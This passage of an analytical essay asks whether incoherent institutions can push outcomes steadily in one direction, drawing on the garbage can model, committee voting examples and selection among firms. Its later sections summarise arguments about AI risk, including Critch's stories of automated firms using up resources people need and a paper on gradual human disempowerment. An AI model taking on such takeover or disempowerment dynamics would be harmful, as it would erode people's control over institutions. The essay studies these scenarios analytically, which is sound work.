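Even these figures are generous, because Cohen and colleagues counted a choice as a resolution if some of its problems left and the organization solved the rest. In an average run, the organization made nine of its ten choices but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. At light load, participants had three times the energy they needed, yet 45 percent of choices solved no problems.

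Important choices were less likely than unimportant ones to resolve problems. In organizations with some hierarchy, flight and oversight accounted for 86 percent of the important choices that came early, compared with 54 percent of the early unimportant ones. Cohen and colleagues connect this with the observation that major decisions in large organizations often seem to just happen.

No structure fixed the trouble. Restricting where problems could go reduced the number of active disputes but left more problems waiting with no one working on them. An organization that let problems go anywhere but let each participant work on only one choice made nearly every decision put to it, with little effort, and solved almost none of its problems.

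The garbage can model gives skeptics about misaligned institutions a stronger case than a majority cycle does. A committee with circular preferences may still be good at carrying out whatever it picks, but the simulated organization isn't. An organization that leaves three-fifths of its problems unsolved seems unlikely to conduct a long campaign against the people who oversee it.

Cohen and colleagues also applied the program to universities that lose money. On their assumptions, a large, rich university solves problems in 68 percent of its choices in good times, 21 percent when the trouble starts and 65 percent later on. The recovery follows from the inputs, because they assumed that the load would grow as money ran short and then shrink as the university attracted fewer demands and its staff had fewer opportunities to leave. An outsider who saw only the percentages might think that the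 university was steering back to a target, and Cohen and colleagues joked that magazines would soon credit presidents with guiding their universities back to peace and progress. A return to an earlier level is therefore weak evidence of optimization pressure unless one knows what caused it.

### The dispute over the program

For almost thirty years, few people examined the program closely. Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran it and found that its participants and problems moved in lockstep, as in the example with four problems. The theory describes loosely connected streams that meet by chance, but in the program, when nothing restricts movement, everyone calculates the same deficits and goes to the same place. Bendor and colleagues concluded that the simulation and the theory are incompatible.

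Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, explain that when a block of problems leaves a choice, the participants leave too, so the program makes decisions with nobody present. They also point out that because all problems leave together, flight never removes only the hardest problem and leaves people to solve the rest, which one would expect to happen at least sometimes. They add that the program has no separate solutions, only the coefficient of 0.6, so it cannot represent an administrator who proposes a computer at every meeting.

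Olsen (2001), in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, replied that the critics had too narrow an idea of what makes political science valuable. According to Fioretti and Lomi, he also defended the lockstep movement because it expresses how members of an organization repeatedly meet the same problems without solving them. That is a reasonable description of some universities, but Cohen and colleagues had presented the repeated meetings as a finding even though they had built the pattern into the model's rules.

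In *Re-examination of "garbage can model" using multi agent simulator* (2006), Nobuyuki Inamizu found that decision makers move together, sometimes along with the problems, when the structure is unsegmented. He later converted the model's original code to run in a spreadsheet. In *Mysteries in the Original Simulation Model* (2015), he reported that the program doesn't distinguish between resolution, oversight and flight, sometimes makes decisions without a decision maker, and initializes empty choices as if they had problems. The missing distinction makes the model's best-known result harder to check, because that result concerns how often each kind of decision occurs.

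Fioretti and Lomi tested how much of the garbage can model would hold up if the program matched the theory. They represented participants, choices, solutions and problems as separate objects that wander at random over a surface and interact when they land on the same square. If a participant, a choice and a solution meet and no problem is present, the organization decides by oversight. If a problem is also present, the organization solves it if the participants are able enough and the solution is good enough. Otherwise, the participants are stuck until one of the choices carries a problem away.

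Five of the eight original findings survived. Most decisions still solved no problem, harder problems made the organization less efficient, many problems lasted a long time, and important choices were the least likely to solve anything. Participants also kept meeting the same problems. In one set of runs, about 63 percent of their encounters with problems were repeats, compared with roughly 13 percent of those with choices and 16 percent of those with solutions. Three findings did not survive: that important problems get solved first, that organizations most often fail to make their most and least important choices, and that the effects of different structures can't be separated.

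Lockstep movement is therefore not necessary for the main result, but Fioretti and Lomi's explanation of that result limits where it applies. Oversight is common in their version because three things are more likely to land on the same square than four. That reason doesn't hold in an organization where managers call a meeting because there is a problem, since the problem is then always present. The finding about important choices arises because everyone and everything can reach the unimportant ones, so more problems meet the right people there.

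### People in place of the program

*Garbage Can in the Lab* (Knudsen, Warglien and Yi, 2012) tested whether people behave as the program assumes. In the experiment, 64 people in Denmark and Italy worked in groups of four on a smaller version of the task, with eight choices, 16 problems and ten periods. A screen showed participants how much effort each choice still needed, and each person decided where to put their own effort. The software moved the problems. Each group played ten times, and solving more problems raised its members' chances of winning 14 euros.

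Knudsen and colleagues compared the groups with a simulation that used the original rule and another in which participants chose at random.

| | People | Original rule | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 16 | 2.98 | 2.64 | 6.04 |
| Choices made, of 8 | 6.31 | 5.82 | 6.78 |
| Choices by flight or oversight | 62% | 60% | 42% |

The people solved very few problems and made about the same share of their decisions by flight or oversight as the program did. They went to the choice nearest to a decision 57 percent of the time and to the one furthest from it 34 percent of the time. They would have solved twice as many problems by choosing at random. They did not improve over the ten rounds. In interviews afterward, some said that members who changed their approach after a failure had confused the others, who then changed theirs.

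These groups had no conflict of interest, because all four members wanted to solve as many problems as possible and were paid for doing so. An observer who saw only their decisions, most of which solved nothing, might well have wrongly concluded that the group had no objective. Disorderly decisions are therefore poor evidence of inconsistent preferences, since they can also come from people who agree about the goal but fail to coordinate. The experiment still partly supports the skeptic, because it shows that a shared objective can have little effect on results. But it doesn't test problematic preferences, which are supposed to be the first property of an organized anarchy.

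Evidence from workplaces is thinner. Glynn, Greve and Rao note in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* that researchers have mostly studied the theory through simulations. They cite a study of open-source software in which a core of programmers worked among a larger group of "nomads", and hard bugs attracted fewer people. In a paper on thirty years of his research, Nobuo Takahashi (2023) recalls that businesspeople in Japan at first denied the existence of *yarisugoshi*, his term for something like decision by flight, but that a questionnaire confirmed it. He considers *yarisugoshi* interesting even if it turns out to be unrelated to the garbage can model.

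### Disorder from day to day and direction over time

Bendor and Shotts (2012), in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*, built three models in which chance plays a large part but participants have preferences. Behavior could be quite chaotic over short periods, but over longer ones the models produced regular patterns, which depended on how much the participants' preferences conflicted, what they paid attention to and how often they made mistakes. This is a problem for skeptics who infer from messy meetings that a body has no direction, because measuring drift requires looking at many decisions.

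Glynn and colleagues show how a steady tendency can arise even where nobody intends it. They treat problems as customers who arrive at a queue at random, and allow the organization to drop some of them. Suppose one clerk takes an hour on average to solve a problem, and one new problem arrives per hour on average. If three problems can wait while the clerk works on another, under their formulas the clerk solves 80 percent of all problems. The average problem takes two hours from arrival to solution, counting a dropped one as taking no time. If none can wait, the clerk solves only 50 percent, but the average time falls to half an hour.

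The second office is four times as good when judged by speed. Glynn and colleagues warn that telephone operators paid by the number of calls they handle may cut off difficult callers, seemingly by accident. Even if the company's managers disagreed about everything else, including what the call center is for, operators would still hang up on callers with complicated problems, and their replacements would have the same reason to do so.

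### What the simulation leaves out

The original simulation can't settle whether incoherent organizations exert optimization pressure, because it leaves out most of what one would need to measure. Total energy is 5.5 units per period in every run, and the simulated university can't add to its ten participants, raise tuition or ask the government for a grant. The model therefore can't show whether an organized anarchy would seek more resources or be indifferent to them.

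The choices also have no content. The program records that the organization made choice 7 and how many problems it solved, but not whether it chose a larger department or a smaller one. Without a direction for each decision, there is no drift to calculate. Preferences are also missing, although they are central to the theory. The participants care only about which choice is nearest to a decision. Fioretti and Lomi's version has the same weakness, and they acknowledge the criticism that such decision makers seem to have no interest in what they decide.

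Cohen and colleagues also assume that organizations survive. All 324 simulated organizations last for 20 periods, however few problems they solve. The simulation therefore doesn't test survival, although they say that their results offer clues to "how organizations survive when they do not know what they are doing".

Cyert and March's model of the firm is more useful here because its members have particular goals and its departments keep theirs over time. A skeptic can point out that the firm as a whole has no consistent ranking of outcomes, lowers its targets after repeated failure and can be led to pay for the same change twice. An opponent can answer that each department consistently pursues its own goal, and that this may be enough to cause harm. Much depends on whether the departments push against each other. Sales and finance do so over the size of the warehouse, and the firm may go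 back and forth for years. But if every department asks for more staff and none is responsible for asking for fewer, their disagreement about the warehouse doesn't stop the payroll from growing.

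## The reply that steady pressure in one direction is enough for harm

People who worry about institutions reply to the skeptic that a body can do harm if it keeps moving one outcome that matters to outsiders in the same direction. It needs to be consistent only about that outcome. A payroll that grows every year costs taxpayers or customers money, whether or not the organization has a consistent view about its warehouse. Inconsistency on other matters makes the body's path more erratic, but over enough decisions even a slight lean in one direction outweighs the erratic movement.

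### Pushing without coherence

This reply takes its basic vocabulary from Grace's idea of a pseudo-agent, a system that pushes toward a goal without being a utility maximizer. Grace points out that only a system that judges every option by one measure must favor whatever would help bring about its goal. A pseudo-agent can make an outcome much more likely in many circumstances and still pass up an excellent opportunity to advance it. She uses "weak pseudo-agents" for systems that resemble maximizers even less than people do, such as her rule-following machine that tidies a house.

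One of her examples is an AI system that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It makes strategic plans and forecasts the market, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because that isn't part of the behavior its designers gave it. She suspects that buyers may prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

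Grace meant this as a reason to doubt that AI will destroy humanity. But a department that asks for more staff in every budget round, out of habit, is a weak pseudo-agent too. It will miss the chance to absorb a neighboring department, but the public will still pay for the extra staff. Grace draws a similar comparison with corporations, which seek power though nobody assumes that their goals are coherent. They cause real problems, but in her view people and other organized groups have kept these under control. She therefore accepts that a body can exert pressure without being coherent, and doubts only that the result is catastrophic.

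Survey respondents rated more intelligent animals, organizations and machines as less coherent, which the survey's author took as evidence against one common fear about AI. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that coherence is neither sufficient nor necessary for harm. A thermostat is consistent, but it is no danger to the person who breaks it. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence, yet it still passes laws that bind people and often harm them.

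He also rewrote the survey's argument from the point of view of an amoeba. An amoeba can do so little that it rarely works against itself, while people do so constantly. People still kill amoebas with soap and bleach, usually without noticing, so incoherence does not make a powerful creature safe.

Gwern allowed that incoherence might reduce the danger somewhat. But to cancel the danger, incoherence would have to grow fast enough to offset the extra power, and he saw no way to measure whether it does. Estimates of power may also already account for incoherence. If someone judges the power of Congress by the laws it has passed, the estimate already reflects the sessions it wasted, and deducting more for incoherence would count them twice.

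These examples are better evidence of harm than of optimization pressure. Amoebas die because people want clean sinks, and a harmful law may need only a majority that lasts one afternoon. A skeptic can accept both, just as the skeptic accepts that a panicking crowd can crush someone. A different kind of example would have to show that a body with no consistent ranking can keep moving in the same direction and start again after a setback.

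### The committee with a random agenda

The three-member committee can provide one. Its majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each member gains 1 for every unit in the shared budget, and an outsider who controlled the agenda could make the committee pay to move through all three projects and back to where it started. Suppose instead that nobody controls the agenda, and a die roll selects one of six proposals in each round. Each proposal pairs one of the three projects, possibly the current one, with a budget increase or cut of 0.5. Members vote for whatever leaves them better off, without looking ahead. If the committee currently has project A, they vote as follows.

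| Proposal | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A, budget +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | passes 3 to 0 |
| Keep A, budget −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | fails 0 to 3 |
| Switch to C, budget +0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | passes 2 to 1 |
| Switch to C, budget −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | passes 2 to 1 |
| Switch to B, budget +0.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 | fails 1 to 2 |
| Switch to B, budget −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | fails 1 to 2 |

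Three of the six proposals pass, and the pattern is the same when the committee has B or C. The project changes in a third of rounds, always from A to C, from C to B or from B to A. The budget rises by 0.5 on two of the six rolls and falls by 0.5 on one, so it grows by an average of (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5)/6, or 1/12 of a unit, per round. Over 120 rounds, the project changes about 40 times on average, going around the circle about 13 times, and the budget grows by an average of 10 units.

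All of this growth comes from the two proposals that keep the same project, an increase and a cut. The committee always accepts the increase and never accepts the cut. Changes of project contribute nothing to the growth, because they come with a cut as often as with an increase.

A committee of three people who all have member 1's preferences is perfectly coherent. Once it has project A, it rejects every proposal except the plain increase, so its budget also grows by 1/12 per round. Circular preferences make the growth less regular but don't slow it.

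The budget's growth doesn't depend on unanimity either. Suppose member 3 dislikes public spending and loses 1 for every unit in the budget. The same proposals pass, whichever project the committee has, because members 1 and 2 can approve a plain increase and block a plain cut without member 3. The strength of the members' preferences about the budget doesn't matter either, as long as they aren't very strong. If a unit were worth only 0.01 to each member, they would cast the same votes. A preference too weak for anyone to campaign on can therefore determine the direction of the budget while the members argue about projects.

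Optimization pressure also has to resume after a disturbance. Suppose a finance minister takes 5 units from the committee after 60 rounds, its entire expected gain so far. The members' votes depend on what a proposal would change, not on the size of the budget, so the budget grows again at the same average rate and recovers in about another 60 rounds. This is enough for the weak reading of "optimizer". But the committee doesn't speed up to recover the loss or look for a way to prevent another cut.

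### When drift outgrows scatter

In the short run, someone watching this committee might see no direction, because the budget moves by half a unit at a time while the drift is only a twelfth of a unit per round. How long the drift takes to show depends on how the half-unit moves and the drift accumulate.

Let d be the drift, the average change per round, and let s be the scatter, measured by the standard deviation of the change in a single round. If the rounds are independent, the expected change after t rounds is d × t. Variances, the squares of standard deviations, also add up from round to round, so the standard deviation of the total is s × √t. After 100 rounds, the expected change is 100 times what it is after one round, but the scatter is only 10 times as large. The two are equal when

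d × t = s × √t, which gives t = (s/d)².

For the committee, the squared change is 0.25 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, so it averages 1/8. The variance is this average minus the square of the drift, or 1/8 − 1/144 = 17/144, so s is about 0.34. Dividing the variance by the square of the drift gives t = 17.

After 17 rounds, the expected gain and the standard deviation are both about 1.4, and the budget still has roughly a 1 in 8 chance of being smaller than at the start. After 68 rounds, the expected gain is twice the standard deviation. After 120 rounds, the expected gain is 10, the standard deviation is about 3.8, and the chance of a smaller budget is well under 1 in 100.

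The coherent committee's drift equals its scatter after only 5 rounds. In this example, then, incoherence mainly affects how soon an observer can detect the growth. If each committee makes one decision a year, drift equals scatter after 5 years for the coherent committee and 17 for the incoherent one.

The formula also partly supports the skeptic. Because the ratio is squared, a committee with the same scatter and a tenth of the drift would need about 1,700 rounds, which is longer than most institutions last. The wait is also longer when decisions come in runs. If each roll of the die settled ten rounds, say because a new government repeats its first budget decision until the next election, the committee would need 17 such periods, or 170 rounds. The drift also has to last. If the members, like Cyert and March's managers, stopped caring about the budget once it reached a target, growth would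 stop there.

Scatter can itself cause harm. Gwern compared powerful but erratic agents to an insurer that sells more and more policies. The insurer's losses become more predictable as a percentage, but the worst possible loss keeps growing. After 17 rounds, the committee's scatter is 100 percent of its expected gain. After 120 rounds, it is only 38 percent of the expected gain but nearly three times as large in units. A supplier whose income depends on the committee's budget could be ruined by a downward swing, even if the long-run trend is up.

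### Who writes the proposals

The random agenda is an important assumption. A hostile outsider who controlled the agenda would offer only changes of project that come with a cut. Every one would pass, and the budget would shrink by 0.5 per round, so the outsider could undo 120 rounds of expected growth in 20. Setting the agenda in one round out of seven would be enough to stop the growth, because six random rounds add 0.5 on average and one hostile round removes it. If the outsider set the agenda more often than that, the budget would shrink.

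A chair who wanted a larger budget could instead propose a plain increase every time. The budget would grow by 0.5 per round, six times as fast as under the random agenda. The same three people can produce steady growth or steady decline, so the skeptic is right that much depends on procedure, but a procedure that always favors growth produces optimization pressure just as well as a preference does. If the people who write an agency's proposals benefit from its growth, the fact that outcomes depend on the agenda is little reason to think the agency is safe.

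The push continues even under a hostile agenda if every member values each budget step more than a majority's members gain by switching projects. In the original example, each winner gains 1 from a switch and loses only 0.5 from the cut, so the offer succeeds. If every unit of budget were worth 3 to each member, each would lose 1.5 from a cut of 0.5, and all would refuse it. Under the random agenda, every increase would pass and every cut would fail, whatever project came with it.

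This protection depends on the size of the cuts an outsider can propose. With a cut of 0.3, each winner would have to give up only 0.9 for a gain of 1, and the outsider could start the money pump again. An agency might defend itself well against the closure of a whole division, which all its members would notice, and still lose money through many small concessions.

Voting on the budget separately is a simpler defense. The committee can then change projects as often as it likes, but a budget cut needs to win its own vote, which it always loses, so the outsider can't charge for the change of project. Members 2 and 3 could still privately agree to accept a cut in return for project C, so the separation works only if it also prevents such deals.

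The table compares these arrangements. In the third row, the committee either has the larger shared stake or votes on one random budget proposal per round, separately from the project. The two cases give the same figures.

| Arrangement | Drift per round | Scatter | Rounds until drift equals scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular preferences, random agenda | +0.08 | 0.34 | 17 |
| Identical members, random agenda | +0.08 | 0.19 | 5 |
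| Circular preferences, larger stake or separate budget vote | +0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Circular preferences, hostile agenda | −0.50 | 0 | no scatter |

### Splitting votes into a ranking and a cycle

The committee's preferences have a consistent part, about the budget, and a circular part, about the projects. In most real bodies the two are harder to tell apart. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives a general method for separating them, using tools that mathematicians had applied to fluid flow and electromagnetism.

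The method starts from the margin between each pair of options. It gives every option a score, chosen so that the differences between scores fit the margins with the smallest sum of squared errors. The scores form a consistent ranking. The cyclic remainder is what is left of the margins after subtracting the score differences.

Suppose an assembly of 100 prefers A to B by a margin of 40 votes, B to C by 40, and C to A by 10. The margins around this cycle add up to 90. With a consistent ranking they would add up to 0, because the gains and losses would cancel. The method spreads the 90 evenly, assigning 30 of each margin to the cycle.

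| Pair | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| B over C | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| C over A | 10 | −20 | 30 |

The ranking part gives A a score of 10, B a score of 0 and C a score of −10, so A ranks above C even though C beats A in a direct vote. When voters have compared every pair, the result is closely related to the Borda count. The sums of squares for the two parts add up to the sum of squares for the margins (600 + 2,700 = 3,300), so by this measure the ranking accounts for 18 percent of the total and the cycle for 82 percent.

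Jiang and colleagues use the size of the remainder to judge how reliable the ranking is. If the remainder is small, the ranking is close to a majority consensus, but if it is large, they conclude that no reasonable ranking of the options exists. They also stress that the remainder may be a real feature of what the voters want rather than error or noise.

The three-member committee shows that a large remainder doesn't rule out a steady push. With six options, made up of the three projects at the current budget and the same three with 0.5 more, the method gives a score of 0.5 to each option with the larger budget and −0.5 to each of the others. It finds no difference between the projects. This ranking accounts for only 23 percent of the total (9 out of 39, using squared margins in votes) and would often mispredict a single vote, but it points in the direction the budget drifts. This is possible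 because drift depends on what doesn't cancel out over many votes, while the remainder measures how badly the ranking fits individual ones.

The result also depends on whether margins come from counting votes or from averaging voters' ratings. Jiang and colleagues allow either. If the committee's members rated the options by how much they value them, every project would have the same average rating of 1. The cycle would disappear, and only the preference for a larger budget would remain.

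The method can also show which comparisons are inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable only for very different foods. A ministry could be like this if it wavered between programs of similar size but always preferred large programs to small ones.

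Inconsistency can also be global. If voters have compared only some pairs of options, six options may form a cycle even though no three of them do. A parliament that compares each new plan only with the previous one could go all the way around such a cycle without finding an inconsistency at any step. But when voters have compared every pair, any cycle means that some three options also form one.

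### Animals that choose in circles

Circular choices can come even from a single, fixed objective. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) demonstrated this with a mathematical model of a foraging animal. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) describes the model. The animal must get through the winter without starving, and it has three ways to look for food, which have the same nutritional value but different chances of success and different risks from predators. At intermediate energy reserves, the strategy that maximizes the animal's fitness includes intransitive choices.

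This happens because an option can be useful even when the animal doesn't choose it. Houston and colleagues describe such an option as insurance against a run of bad luck. For example, an animal may be able to rely on a safe but unproductive feeding place today if a dangerous, productive one will still be available should it begin to starve. Without that fallback, it may need to build up its reserves now. Its choice between two places therefore depends on what both would offer if its luck turned bad, so its choices from different pairs may not fit a single ranking.

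The result doesn't depend on starvation. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain can also violate transitivity, because the food available now is a clue to what will be available soon. The University of Bristol's summary, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, gives the example of a developer who renovates one house at a time.

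Suppose the developer plans to retire in eight months. House A would bring a profit of $30,000 after three months, and house B $60,000 after eight. If these are the only houses, B is better. But if house C will come up for sale in three months and bring $50,000 after another five, the developer should buy A and then C, for a total of $80,000. Adding house C reverses the choice between A and B, although the developer's goal hasn't changed.

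Veit, following the philosopher Samir Okasha, concludes that we should judge the strategy and not the single choice. He considers this a better answer to the money pump than the objection that people's preferences may change over a lifetime. It also weakens the skeptic's evidence about institutions. A ministry that chooses a road over a railway, a railway over a port and a port over a road may have no objective, or it may be keeping a fallback available for a bad year. The three choices alone don't show which. But the animal in the model ranks final outcomes consistently, because it does whatever gives it the best prospects. Its coherence is therefore hidden, whereas the committee has no such ranking of projects to discover.

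It is less certain how often real animals choose in circles. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reexamined data from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive choice.

*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a stronger case from a later experiment on roundworms. At certain doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The experimenters ruled out a majority cycle among worms with different tastes and traced the pattern to interactions within single sensory neurons. The worm resembles the committee more closely than Houston's forager does, because its circular choices come from how its parts interact rather than from a plan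 for the winter. All three chemicals normally attract these worms, so a worm with no consistent favorite among them can still keep moving toward the smell of food.

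## Selection among firms, agencies and states as a source of pressure

The three-member committee's budget grows because its members want more money. Competition could produce the same kind of pressure without anyone wanting it. If institutions that behave in a certain way grow faster or survive longer than others, that behavior becomes more common. The pressure then comes from selection among institutions, so it may not matter whether any one of them ranks outcomes consistently.

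### Survival without a plan

The economist Armen Alchian gave this argument its classic form in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). When the future is uncertain, every action has a range of possible results, and the action with the higher average may also carry the greater risk of loss. Alchian argued that managers therefore can't use "maximize profit" as a guide to action. But firms that make a profit still stay in business, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and those that keep losing money disappear. A mediocre firm can do well if its competitors are worse.

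Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations, so soon only the travelers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might credit them with foresight. If the gas supply moves to another road, travelers stranded there can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes even though nobody has changed route.

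The same can happen with wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers and more machines now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm then uses fewer workers, even if no firm has laid anyone off.

Alchian thought that real firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup or advertising policy, instead of acting at random. He also thought that some copy badly and find something better by accident. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection.

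Selection among firms is optimization pressure on the weak reading, because the population of firms moves in one direction and resumes that movement after a disturbance. But selection can only favor what somebody has already tried. It has no foresight, so it can't plan a campaign the way Grace's maximizing thermostat would.

Survival by luck can also look like the result of selection. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand if players left the game to their heirs. A ministry's age is therefore poor evidence that it does anything to survive, unless we also know how many similar bodies began and failed.

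### Random buyers and random traders

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that limits on people's choices may also produce order from random behavior. Suppose each shopper in a crowd has $100 and spends a random amount of it on coffee, with every amount equally likely. At $1 a bag, a shopper can buy anything from 0 to 100 bags, and the average is 50. At $2 a bag, nobody can buy more than 50, and the average falls to 25. Demand falls as the price rises, as it does in the textbook model of rational buyers.

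The amounts don't have to be equally likely. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, proved that if shoppers spend an average fraction *a* of their income *I* on a good, whatever its price *p*, they buy *a* × *I*/*p* units on average. A rational consumer who always spent that fraction on the good would buy the same amount. So the crowd's average purchases are coherent even though each shopper's choices are not. The committee is the reverse case, because its members are coherent but the group is not.

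Becker's result for shoppers, however, comes entirely from their budgets, without any selection among them. Selection does affect producers, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). When the price rises, more ways of making a product cover their costs, and when it falls, more firms go out of business. Shalizi concludes that the pattern depends on rules and institutions, such as the rule that firms can't lose money forever, and that different institutions would produce different patterns. A public agency that runs over its budget may get more money the next year, so Becker's argument about producers doesn't automatically apply to it.

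Becker wrote that irrational households can make up a rational market, but Sundstrom (2014) warns that such a market isn't necessarily efficient. Shoppers who choose at random buy less coffee when it costs more, but the coffee doesn't necessarily go to the people who like it most. According to Econlib, the economist Israel Kirzner replied to Becker in 1962 that a market can't reach equilibrium unless at least some people act purposefully, because somebody has to set the prices.

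Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, later tested how much purpose a market needs by replacing human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes five markets with different supply and demand, each with 12 traders divided into buyers and sellers. Buyers knew what a unit was worth to them and sellers knew what it cost them, but no one knew anyone else's figures. Anyone could name a price at any time, and a trade occurred when a bid met or exceeded an offer. The human traders were graduate business students. The programs picked whole-number prices from 1 to 200 at random and did not learn. One kind could name any price in that range, while the other could not buy for more than a unit was worth to it or sell for less than cost.

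Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the total gain from trade divided by the largest possible gain. Suppose two buyers value a unit at 120 and 90, and two sellers have costs of 80 and 110. The largest possible gain is 40, when only the first buyer and the first seller trade. If the other two also trade, they lose 20 between them, and efficiency falls to 50 percent. In the experiment, the students and the programs that could not trade at a loss both achieved close to 99 percent. The unrestricted programs achieved no more than about 90 percent.

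Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency comes mostly from the structure of the auction rather than the traders' motives or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject this conclusion. They argue that the ban on losses describes how the traders behave, since each one accepts only trades that don't hurt it, and is not a market rule. To enforce it as a rule, they say, the organizers would have to question buyers about what they wanted, search them and confiscate any extra money. They also dispute the claim that prices in these markets converge. In a typical period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with the random programs and 1.70 with people.

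The random traders were consistent only in refusing losses, whereas the three-member committee accepted three offers in a row that left every member worse off. Competition might eventually remove such committees because they would run out of money, but only if nobody rescued them.

### How fast selection works

A simple calculation shows how strong selection can be. Suppose half of all institutions, measured by their budgets, grow by 3 percent a year and the other half by 1 percent. After 50 years, the ratio of the fast type to the slow type is

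(1.03/1.01)^50 ≈ 2.67,

so the fast type holds 2.67/3.67, or about 73 percent, of the total. The combined growth rate has risen from 2 percent a year to nearly 2.5 percent, although no institution has changed its own. A difference in death rates would have much the same effect. If both types grew by 3 percent but 2 percent of the slow type closed each year, the fast type would again hold about 73 percent.

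If a government cut the fast institutions back to half of the total in year 50, they would hold 73 percent again by year 100.

But the calculation assumes that a fast-growing institution keeps growing fast. If 5 percent of each type instead switches to the other after each year's growth, the fast type's share levels off at about 54 percent within a few decades. The table compares several assumptions.

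| Switching each year | Fast type's share after 50 years | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | nearly 100% |
| 1% of each type | 65% | 70% |
| 5% of each type | 54% | 54% |
| 5% of the slow type copies the fast, none switches back | 98% | nearly 100% |

Most of the change in the last row comes from copying. Even if both types grew at the same rate, the copied type would hold 96 percent after 50 years. The imitation Alchian describes can therefore have a much stronger effect than differences in growth, provided that institutions can tell what made others successful and adopt it.

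Selection can favor an organization that behaves inconsistently, as long as the trait that affects its growth persists. A university could keep changing its curriculum, priorities and leadership but never close a department, and that habit would be enough for selection to favor it. Skeptics are right, though, that selection has little effect on an organized anarchy that expands one year and contracts the next, because selection depends on traits that last.

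### Inertia and slow turnover

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in the 1970s and 1980s that organizations find it hard to change their basic structure, so populations of organizations change largely because some die and others replace them. This supports the case for selection, since inertia makes traits persist. But they also argued that selection favors inertia, because customers and regulators prefer organizations that do the same thing reliably and can account for what they do. An organization that survives for this reason may be good only at staying the same, not at pursuing growth. Inertia also slows copying, and without copying the fast type's share in the calculation is 73 percent after 50 years instead of 98.

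States are an even harder case, because they are few and seldom disappear. If two types of state grew equally fast but one had an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of disappearing each year, the other type's share would rise only from 50 to 55 percent in 200 years. With around 200 states in the world, a few wars decided by luck could easily outweigh that. Selection among states by elimination is therefore weak. If competition shapes states, it probably does so mainly because some grow richer or stronger and the rest copy them. How often companies and agencies close is a separate empirical question.

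### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied this kind of reasoning to society in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result regardless of who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It also makes little difference who is in front.

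Everyone in that group wants to eat, so the example shows only that a process can run without a particular leader. Critch's "production web" stories come closer to a process that nobody wants. In one, companies automate their managers first, and in another, their engineers. In both, companies that don't automate fall behind, while those that do trade more and more with each other and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. In a third, business moves from countries with strict rules to countries with looser ones, and the stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance.

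Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps correcting the course of events, but he advises against treating the process itself as an agent. Shutting down one company would not stop the process, because another would take over its role, so he recommends reducing the pressure to compete as well as making each system safe. He also says that some robust processes are good, including those that keep highly reliable organizations running. His stories show how the result could stay the same when the details change, but he assumes that the pressure is strong enough and doesn't estimate it.

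*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why such pressure might have been fairly harmless until now. People control institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions can't function without them. A state that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. The harm ideologies could do has also been limited, because those that badly damaged their own communities tended to disappear along with them.

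In Alchian's example, the traffic depends on where the gas is. Institutions have similarly needed people's work, taxes and cooperation, and those that obtained them survived. If AI systems could supply the same things, a state or firm could grow without serving people. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist replacing people will lose out to those who don't. Selection would favor different institutions without becoming stronger. The argument is hard to test because, as they acknowledge, nobody has seen large societies run without human labor.

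### Doubts about the pressure to compete

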